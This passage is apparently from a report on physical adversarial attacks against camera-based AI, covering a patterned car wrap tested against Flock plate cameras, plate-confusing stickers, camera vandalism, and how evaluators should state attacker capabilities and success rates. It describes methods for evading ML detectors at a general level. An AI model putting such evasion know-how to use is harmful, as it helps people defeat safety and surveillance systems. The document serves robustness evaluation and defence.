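Giving a model tools can also create vulnerabilities that don't show up when the model is tested alone. One agent in *RedPhys* writes code to examine parts of a picture more closely. With patches and some kinds of noise, its error rate was up to 8 points higher than that of the same model without tools, because zooming in made the altered areas more prominent.

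### A wrapped Toyota and a number-plate camera

The best-documented recent attempt outside the laboratory targeted a roadside camera sold by Flock Safety. The company's cameras photograph passing vehicles and turn details such as the number plate and colour into searchable records. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern meant to make the camera miss the car, then drove it past one at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas.

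Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses a model that creates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. According to TechSpot, Swearingen reports about 31 million of these tests and says the patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors tested. These include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

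Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* concludes from this that the patterns can fool all three companies' products. This doesn't follow, because a company may retrain an open-source detector on its own pictures, set a different threshold or add other checks. The 31 million tests are also a poor measure of reliability, since most of them were steps in the search for a pattern that works.

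The Def Con drive tested the actual product, and Swearingen said it proved the pattern effective. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, writes that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing, and that Swearingen found the wheels challenging. Carscoops cautioned in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* that this was a single test and that no video was available yet.

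In September, a video from Donut Media, the car channel that had helped with the wrap, gave a less favourable picture. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes tests of the Yaris in three states:

| Covering | Result |
|---|---|
| None | camera over 90% confident that it saw a vehicle |
| Pattern on the body | camera still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
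| Pattern on the body and windows | camera did not trigger |

Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence score is at least 75%. Neither TechSpot nor Carscoops reports any response from Flock, so this threshold and the August result come only from people involved in the project. The August reports don't mention covered windows, and it is unclear whether the car had them at Def Con.

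The tests did not include a plain covering of the same size for comparison. Covering the windows removes one of a car's most recognisable features, so a plain grey wrap over the body and windows might have hidden the car just as well. In the aerial study by Shrestha and colleagues, a plain grey square had much of the effect of a computed decal. The Toyota test shows that the complete covering can work on this camera, but not that the pattern was responsible.

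The wrap has further problems as a way to avoid being tracked. It covers the windows, so the car isn't safe to drive, and anyone who saw it would remember it. The wrap also has to work at every camera on the route. If it succeeded at 90% of cameras, independently, a car passing ten of them would avoid detection at all ten only 35% of the time. One detection could be worse than usual for the driver, because few cars look like this one and Flock says its system can also identify vehicles by details such as decals and body style.

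Carscoops also describes a smaller and possibly more practical attack, a clear number-plate sticker made by the journalist Benn Jordan. People can read the plate through it, but it confuses plate-reading software. A test of the sticker would also need a careful control. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read only 29% of plates correctly, so a misread plate there would be weak evidence that the sticker had worked.

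### What people do instead

Opposition to Flock's cameras has given many people a motive to evade them, and most of the reported methods need no machine learning. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear* describes a website that plans routes around known cameras and online discussions of reflective or tinted plate covers. People have also painted over cameras or knocked them down. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man in Florida who used a pool skimmer against a camera and another person who copied him. In *Vigilantism comes for Flock*, Whittaker (2026) calls the destruction a growing campaign across the United States.

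Avoiding cameras and breaking them are real-life equivalents of knocking over the stop sign, the attack described by Gilmer and colleagues. Using a route planner to avoid cameras is cheaper than a wrap, works against any detector and is legal. Breaking a camera is legally risky but disables it for every passing car. The reports are a biased sample because broken cameras are easier to notice than successful disguises. Still, they show that people with a strong motive and many cameras to attack often choose simple methods.

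Research on computer security reached a similar conclusion earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), a group from universities and industry, stated it in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Most white-box attacks depend on gradients, which give the direction in which to change an input to increase a model's error. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to design an attack.

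*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects intruders in network traffic. Attackers normally can't inspect such a system or query it freely, and they must keep the traffic valid. The paper therefore describes simple changes that require no knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

The argument applies only partly to cameras. An attacker can buy a car with a sign reader and test patterns on it in private, as Morgulis and colleagues did on a test track. Swearingen could drive past a live Flock camera. Both found patterns by screening or trial and error on other software and then tried them on the product. Neither needed the product's gradients, so hiding the model's inner workings would not have stopped them.

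Attackers can also use a pattern that someone else has computed. noRecognition is crowdfunding printed T-shirts and hoodies, and Swearingen says that vehicle skins could follow. One skilled person can design a fixed pattern that thousands of people then wear, so the number of attacks would no longer be limited by how few people have the necessary skills. However, camera companies can easily obtain a widely sold pattern and train against it.

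### Reading a thin incident record

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined mainly these, along with well-known papers that describe their attacks as practical or real. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. Such cases prove that an attack is possible, but counting them as incidents would exaggerate how often criminals use it.

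The shortage of clear malicious cases has at least three possible explanations: few people try, few successes come to light, or the attack isn't worth the trouble. The third has the most support for printed patterns, because an easier method usually exists, and it would also explain why there might be few attempts. But it doesn't apply equally to every attack in this section, since a striped board or a written sign may be as easy to use as the alternatives.

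These attacks may often go undetected, because investigators would look for an attack only if they already suspected one. A car that brakes for a false obstacle appears to have a fault, and the stereo errors can also occur naturally. Deliberate scratches on a lens look like wear. If a disguise defeats a plate reader, the system has no record of the vehicle.

Suppose a database contains no successful attacks of some kind. The number that could have occurred depends on the share that are recognised and reported. If that share were half, more than about 4 successes would be unlikely, at 95% confidence. If it were one in a hundred, nearly 300 could have gone unrecorded at the same confidence level. Nobody has measured the reporting rate for physical attacks on cameras, so we can't tell from the record which case is closer to the truth.

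Even a complete record could not replace a robustness test, because how often people successfully attack a system depends on their motives and alternatives as well as on the model. A manufacturer could reasonably use the record to decide which attacks to defend against first. But an empty record would not be evidence that the camera could withstand an attack, since the record would also be empty if nobody had tried one.

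## How evaluators should state what the attacker can do

A robustness test can provide evidence that a lack of recorded incidents cannot, but only about the kind of attacker the testers imitated. Readers therefore need a description of that attacker as well as the score. A digital limit such as 8/255 fits on one line, but it takes longer to describe what a person can do with a printer, a ladder and an afternoon.

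### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim about physical attacks has eleven parts. Experiments described earlier show how much most of them matter.

| Part | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | hiding a sign, faking one, or forcing a chosen answer | the printed turtle's success rate was 82% or 98%, depending on the goal |
| Knowledge | what the attacker knows of the model, defence, tracker and braking rule | redesigning patches around braking distance raised missed stops from zero to about 70% |
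| Access | whether the attacker can touch the object or camera, or practise on the product | scratching a lens requires reaching it |
| Materials | ink, tape, lamps, screens | coloured ink may be invisible to a thermal camera |
| Size and placement | centimetres, and the permitted surfaces | the same sticker can fill 0.1% of the frame and 31% of the crop |
| Money and time | budget, working hours, computing | a short search made a moderate constraint look helpful to the attacker |
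| Tries | objects made, and attempts with each | a 5% chance per photograph becomes 64% over 20 |
| Conditions | distance, angle, light, weather, speed, and who controls each | a patch may work only close up |
| Unit of success | a frame, an encounter or the whole system's behaviour | a car can miss a sign in most frames and still stop |
| Controls | the clean object, and a plain covering of the same size | a grey square can do much of a decal's work |
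| Uncertainty | how many independent objects, places and runs | three failures prove little |

Whoever controls a condition determines how to report it. Let a be the object that the attacker makes, u the conditions that the attacker chooses, and w the conditions left to chance. The success rate of the best attack is

max over a and u of E[s(a, u, w)], averaging over w

For a sticker on a stop sign, u includes the choice of sign and the sticker's position, while w includes each car's speed and the weather. For patterned glasses worn at an unstaffed door, u also includes the face's distance and angle, so a tester who averages over angles understates the risk.

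For a moving camera, the most useful unit for measuring attack success is usually an encounter, such as one car's approach to one sign, though success rates per frame help engineers find the fault. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that plan by predicting what will happen next, similarly separates errors in the model, the plan, the machine's behaviour and its operation.

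### Guidance from machine-learning research

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and includes a long checklist of common mistakes. It also applies to critics of a defence. If a defence claims to resist changes up to some size, an attack with larger changes may teach researchers something useful, but it doesn't refute the claim. A precise statement of what the attacker can do therefore protects an honest defender from unfair criticism and lets others know exactly what to test.

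Several of the guide's checks also apply to printed objects. The attack's success rate should not fall when the tester allows a larger sticker. With a large enough change, accuracy should drop to the level of guessing. If a car still recognizes a sign whose whole face is hidden, the tester should find out what other information it is using. If doubling the length of the search raises the success rate, the original search was too short.

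When an attacker must use one fixed patch, the tester should score each candidate patch over all the camera positions and report the result for the most effective one. Carlini and colleagues advise testers who run several attacks to count an input as broken if any of them succeeds on it. This is right for an attacker who can edit each image, but it needs changing for a fixed object. Suppose a tester prints five patches, photographs each from the same 100 positions, and counts a position as a failure if any patch worked there. The result describes an attacker who swaps patches while the car is approaching. If the attacker can choose a different patch for each sign, the tester can take the most effective patch for each sign, but not for each frame.

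Neither the guide nor the NIST taxonomy has separate entries for materials, placement, cost or the number of objects. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It lists six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the source code and the ability to query the model. A sticker on a sign fits best under "testing data control", which also covers edits to the image file. The taxonomy describes physically realizable attacks, but its categories don't separate an attacker who can edit the pixels from one who can alter only the sign.

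Vassilev and colleagues place a range of "gray-box" attacks between white-box and black-box ones. In a gray-box attack, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Someone who has bought a car and read the supplier's papers is in roughly this position. Vassilev and colleagues also note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per attack. Sending 1,000 queries to an online service may take minutes, but if each query requires a three-minute drive past a sign, they take 50 hours. A claim about a physical attacker should therefore give the number of queries and how long each one takes.

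### Rating the attacker's effort

Evaluators in product security have considered attackers' money, time and equipment for much longer. Common Criteria (2022) is an international scheme for certifying products such as smartcards. Under its evaluation method, a product passes if, in its intended surroundings, it resists an attacker with a stated level of resources, called the "attack potential". The evaluator also reports the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that each remaining weakness would take to exploit.

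The evaluator assigns points to each of these five factors and adds them up. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives the point values used in EVITA, a European project on car security. A total of 0 to 9 is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and above 24 "beyond high". The table applies this scale to three ways of putting a harmful pattern on a sign. The ratings are illustrative, and another evaluator might choose differently.

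| Factor (range of points) | Computing a pattern from a leaked copy of the model | Finding one by trial and error on a bought car | Printing a pattern that someone else has posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (0–19) | up to a month: 4 | up to six months: 10 | a day: 0 |
| Expertise (0–8) | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | none: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system (0–11) | internal to the company: 7 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
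| Opportunity (0–10) | brief access to a few signs: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment (0–9) | ordinary: 0 | specialised: 4 | ordinary: 0 |
| Total | 18, moderate | 21, high | 1, basic |

Under the rules for one of the higher levels of evaluation, a product fails if an attacker rated below "high" can exploit it. Suppose the only known way to find a working pattern is trial and error on a car the attacker has bought. The product passes, and the evaluator records a residual weakness. Then someone posts the pattern online. The car and the pattern have not changed, but the attack now scores 1 point instead of 21, and the product would fail.

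Smartcard evaluators already give separate points for finding an attack and for carrying it out, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, which compares their scale with the general one. Time spent carrying out the attack earns more points, from 3 for less than a day to 10 for more than four months, compared with 1 to 6 for finding it. This split suits printed patterns well, because only one person has to find the attack. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds another useful factor, access to samples. For a car, that would be the number of vehicles the attacker can buy, borrow or ruin.

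Common Criteria would also improve test records, because it requires evaluators to write down the starting conditions, set-up and expected results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Evaluators may leave out an attack that the surroundings prevent, for instance because only authorised people can reach the device, but they must record the reason. A company that relies on a guard to spot strange glasses would therefore have to state that in writing.

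The scheme is less suited to attacks that work only some of the time. Under it, a repeated test should give the same overall result, and evaluators classify weaknesses as exploitable or residual. A patch that makes the car miss a sign on one approach in ten is exploitable in some sense, but the verdict does not record that rate. A physical robustness claim needs to state both the attacker's effort and the attack's success rate.

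Carmakers have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under it, the manufacturer identifies threats, works out the paths an attacker could take, and rates each path's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe three ways to do the rating. One uses the five factors above, another uses a formula from a common scoring system for software flaws, and the third gives higher ratings to attacks that can be made more remotely. It is unclear how the third applies to a sticker, since the attacker has to stand next to the sign but never has to go near the car. The standard doesn't specify how to carry out these steps, so two manufacturers could follow it and rate the same sticker differently.

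It does require a manufacturer that keeps or shares a risk instead of reducing it to write a "cybersecurity claim", according to Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues. A company that judges sticker attacks too unlikely to address would therefore have to say so, at least in its own files.

EVITA adds a rating for controllability, from C1, where an average driver could avoid the accident, to C4, where nobody could. Tesla's answer to the lane-sticker attack was in effect a claim about controllability, and under EVITA the company would have had to rate it.

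### Fake fingerprints and the AI Act

Tests of fingerprint and face readers offer a better model for reporting success rates. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks with fakes, such as a silicone finger or a printed photograph of a face. It requires a separate error rate for each type of fake, and summarises a given level of attack potential by the worst type instead of the average. Suppose a reader wrongly accepts 1% of printed photographs and 40% of silicone masks. An attacker who can make a mask will use one, so the relevant rate is 40%, not the 20.5% average from testing equal numbers of each. The same rule would stop a camera maker from reporting a low attack success rate by averaging one dangerous patch with nineteen weak ones.

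EU law requires less detail about the attacker. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems start later. Article 15 names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address "where appropriate", but it doesn't require providers to describe the attacker. Article 13 comes closer, because it requires the instructions for use to state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity, along with known circumstances that could affect it. A careful provider could include a full threat model there, but the article doesn't require details of the attacker's knowledge, materials or number of tries. Providers that follow the EU's supporting standards are presumed to comply, so the wording of those standards may matter more in practice than the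 wording of the article.

For cars, the Act mostly defers to the separate law on vehicle approval, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by an AI component's errors or by hardware faults. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. Of these texts, it comes closest to making a carmaker write down its assumptions about attackers, but its ratings inform the company's own risk decisions and are not a public statement of what the car can withstand.

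### What a run of failed attacks can show

Suppose an attack has the same probability p of success in each of n independent trials. The chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
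| 300 | 1% |

For 20 trials or more, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. One success in 20 trials raises the bound from 14% to 22%. In the tests of four car models, each attack that failed in all three runs could, taken alone, have a success rate as high as 63%.

The word "independent" does most of the work here. Twenty photographs of one sticker on one sign in one afternoon are closer to one trial than to twenty. A rough correction divides the number of photographs by

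1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of photographs per sign and r is the correlation between results on the same sign. With 300 photographs of 15 signs, m is 20. If r is 0.5, the 300 photographs are worth about 29 independent ones, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%.

Shrestha and colleagues had this problem with their printed decals. Counting each of the seven camera positions as one trial raises their upper bound from 13.3% to 35%. In their simulated tests, they dealt with the problem by estimating uncertainty from repeated resamples of the test set, drawing vehicles at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the result each time. But the test set had only three vehicles, so one resample in nine contains the same vehicle three times (3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9). These resamples determine the ends of the interval, and an effect looks certain only if it appears on all three vehicles. Rendering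 more pictures of the same three vehicles would not have helped.

The statistical interval doesn't cover attacks that the tester didn't try, because attackers don't choose patches at random. Evaluators should therefore report the interval separately from the evidence that the search was thorough, such as how many designs the tester tried, how long the search took, and whether the designers knew about the tracker and brakes.

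### Controls, distances and missing results

A control of the same size can greatly change how a result is interpreted. In the aerial study, the unoptimised marking alone produced between a third and nine tenths of each detector's raw attack success rate. (The paper puts the lower end at a half, but for Faster R-CNN the figures are 1.1% for the marking and 3.2% for one of the decals.) Shrestha and colleagues add that tests of defences need the same control, because a defence may reduce missed vehicles by helping the detector cope with any object on the roof, without countering the optimised pattern.

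Testing the object without the attack is a separate control. Shrestha and colleagues exclude cases in which the model misses the vehicle even without a decal, and if no cases remain, they report the attack success rate as undefined rather than zero. A zero at 60 metres would wrongly suggest that the car is safe there if the model can't detect the object from that distance even without an attack.

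An overall success rate depends on the viewpoints the tester chose, which is another reason to report results by distance and angle. Seen from nearly overhead, the simulated decal succeeded in 69.1% of views in the lowest range of heights and 3.6% in the highest. A test of the same decal and model would correctly report a success rate of 56% if 80% of its views came from the lowest range and the rest from the highest, but 17% if only 20% came from the lowest. With the separate rates, a reader can calculate the average for the heights at which a particular drone flies.

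Varying two conditions together can hide which of them matters, so the researchers kept the viewing angle nearly overhead when they compared heights. AdvScene's operational envelopes chart nine such conditions one at a time, though a test on real roads might be practical for only two or three.

### One claim rewritten

Take a company that advertises its car as "92% robust to physical attacks". This might mean that the camera read the sign in 92% of frames, that 92% of the patterns tried never worked while the other 8% always did, or that the car stopped on 92% of approaches. The attacker might be a research team with the source code or a teenager with a marker pen. Here is a full version, in which every number and detail is hypothetical:

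> The claim covers one car model running software version 4.1. The attacker wants the car to drive through a stop sign. They have a full copy of the software, one car to practise on, three months and €20,000. They may stick one flat vinyl print, up to 30 by 30 cm, anywhere on the face of the sign. They may not touch the victim's car or change the print later. The testers designed 40 prints with knowledge of the tracker and the braking rule, picked the best one on a test track, and then used only that one. They chose 100 stop signs at random from a city's records and drove towards each once, at 50 km/h, in dry daylight. The car failed to stop at 8 of the 100 signs (95% interval: 3.5% to 15.2%), and 7 of those failures were among the 30 approaches with the sun low. With a plain grey print of the same size, it failed at 2 of the same signs, and with no print it stopped at all of them.

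The headline figure is still 92%, but readers can now use it to estimate missed stops. At a junction that 500 of these cars cross each day, an 8% failure rate means about 40 missed stops a day from a single print. The pattern itself accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points. If the 2 signs missed with the grey print were also missed with the patterned one, then 6 signs were missed only with the patterned print and none only with the grey one. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

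The height of the sun matters most. The failure rate was 7 in 30 (23%) with a low sun and 1 in 70 (1.4%) otherwise. An attacker can't move the sun but can pick a sign where drivers face it during the evening rush. Low sun is then a condition the attacker chooses, and the relevant rate is 23%, with an interval from 10% to 42%. The company could reasonably publish both this rate and the overall 8%, but publishing only the 8% would hide the case a sensible attacker would choose.

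The full version makes no promise about

- larger prints, several prints, or coverings on anything other than the sign
- false stop signs, altered speed limits or hidden pedestrians
- night, rain, snow or other speeds
- lamps, lasers, written messages or damage to the camera
- other models, or later versions of the software
- a better print than the testers managed to find

Only a certificate could put the last item back, and only within the limits of its proof.

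Companies may object that such a statement helps attackers. It does reveal that low sun is a weak point, but an attacker could probably discover that in a week with one car, and the statement doesn't have to include the pattern. A company could also give the full test record to a regulator or an independent laboratory and publish only the summary above, though outsiders would then have to trust whoever read the full record.

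### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about how far a claim should limit the attacker. Some want as few limits as possible, because attacks improve and published defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies that together defeated 23 proposed defences or detection methods, and a history of defences that looked good only against weak attackers. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects limits on the attacker's computing power. A defence is no safer than an equally robust one just because an attack on it takes ten seconds to compute instead of one.

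The other camp thinks that focusing on this attacker draws effort away from the people who actually attack systems. Vassilev and colleagues also give evidence for this view. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later said that a man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

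These samples show that simple attacks are common, and a test that uses only computed patterns would miss them. The samples can't show how rare sophisticated attacks are, because ID.me counted only the attempts it caught. The phishing pages were ones the detector classified with low confidence, so an attack that made it give a wrong answer with high confidence would have been left out.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how hard a sophisticated attack is for someone who starts from a published paper. They rebuilt GRAPHITE, a method for designing patches that fool traffic-sign classifiers. The released code had technical faults, and the GRAPHITE paper left out settings they needed. Their version succeeded under 75.4% of the random changes the method had prepared for, close to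 the original code's 77.5%, but under only 55.0% of a different set of changes. In a further simulation, the success rate fell from 70% to 35% when the picture was brighter, to 23% when the perspective changed, and to between 7% and 18% with all the changes at once. They also printed patches on office paper and stuck them to a real stop sign in a laboratory, where a small turn of the camera could determine whether the attack worked.

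Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks currently take a significant investment, and that randomly defacing a sign might work as well. They argue that an analyst should not rate a harder method as very likely if an easier one gives the same result. Similarly, under EVITA's rule, when an attacker can choose between several methods, the feasibility of the whole attack is that of the easiest one. A patch defence therefore doesn't lower the risk of a missed stop sign while it is still easy to paint over the sign or knock it down.

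The strict camp has a good reply to the experiments. Hamon and Junklewitz changed the light and perspective after designing the patches. An attacker who expected bright light would design for it, so the 7% is a result for one tool's patches, not a limit on the attack. The redesigned stop-sign patches show how wrong it can be to treat such a result as a limit. Much of the effort also went into programming, and AI agents now do a great deal of that work.

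The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues' checklist tells anyone who defends a system for security reasons to model a realistic adversary, and *Obfuscated Gradients* objects only to unrealistic constraints. They disagree mainly about which limits will last. A limit on skill, computing or secrecy can disappear in a day, when someone releases a tool or leaks a model. A limit on action tends to last longer, because a person at the roadside can't repaint the sky or edit the camera's memory, however clever they are. This favours assuming that the attacker knows a lot and can search extensively, but can touch only what a real attacker could. That assumption doesn't settle every case, because some physical limits also weaken over time. For example, flexible screens may become cheap enough to leave on a signpost, and the attacker would then no longer have to commit to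 one pattern.

How strong an attacker is and how realistic it is are separate questions. An evaluator who gives the attacker unlimited computing power but limits the change to each pixel to 8/255 still excludes attacks in which someone wears a wig.

### Reporting a ladder of attackers

When the sets of attacks are nested, each one includes every attack in the set before it and adds others, much like the five levels of constraint in the decal study. An evaluator can then report several sets and let readers choose among them. The table continues the stop sign example, again with hypothetical numbers.

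| The attacker may use | Missed stops in 100 with the best newly added attack | Missed stops to report |
|---|---|---|
| tape, paint and plain shapes | 6 | 6 |
| also patterns that others have published | 3 | 6 |
| also patterns found by trial and error on a bought car | 8 | 8 |
| also a full copy of the software | 14 | 14 |

The values in the last column never decrease from one rung to the next, because an attacker with more options can still use the earlier ones. Reporting 3 on the second rung would suggest that an attacker who can download a pattern is less dangerous than one who can only use tape.

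Evaluators who distrust secrecy can use the bottom row of this table, and those who worry about vandals can use the top one. The gap between the rows shows where to spend money. The bottom figure, 14 missed stops, is more than twice the top one, so the car's safety depends partly on nobody publishing an effective pattern. If tape had caused 13 missed stops, work on computed patterns could wait.

Certification bodies already rank attackers by level. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification scheme, uses the five levels of attack potential and explains what an evaluation leaves out. An evaluation that tests resistance to basic attackers has to report known weaknesses at the next level up, enhanced-basic, but does not consider attacks that need moderate resources or more. A buyer who sees only the certificate could easily miss this limit. Reporting a success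 rate for each level tested, and "not tested" for the levels above, would make it obvious.

Rungs can be compared only if the car, signs, conditions and unit of success stay the same on each, and if the testers search about equally hard. Otherwise a difference between rungs may reflect the weather or the testers' effort. Stickers, false signs, lamps and scratched lenses need separate ladders, since none of these sets of attacks contains another. Four ladders with four rungs each and 100 approaches per rung require 1,600 approaches for one version of the software, not counting controls. Most manufacturers would have to test the lower rungs on the road and much of the rest in simulation, and label each result accordingly.

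A ladder also needs a date, because its figures can change when an attack is published. If someone posts a pattern that took a full copy of the software to design, anyone with a printer can then use it. The pattern moves from the bottom row to the second, and the second row's figure becomes 14 missed stops.
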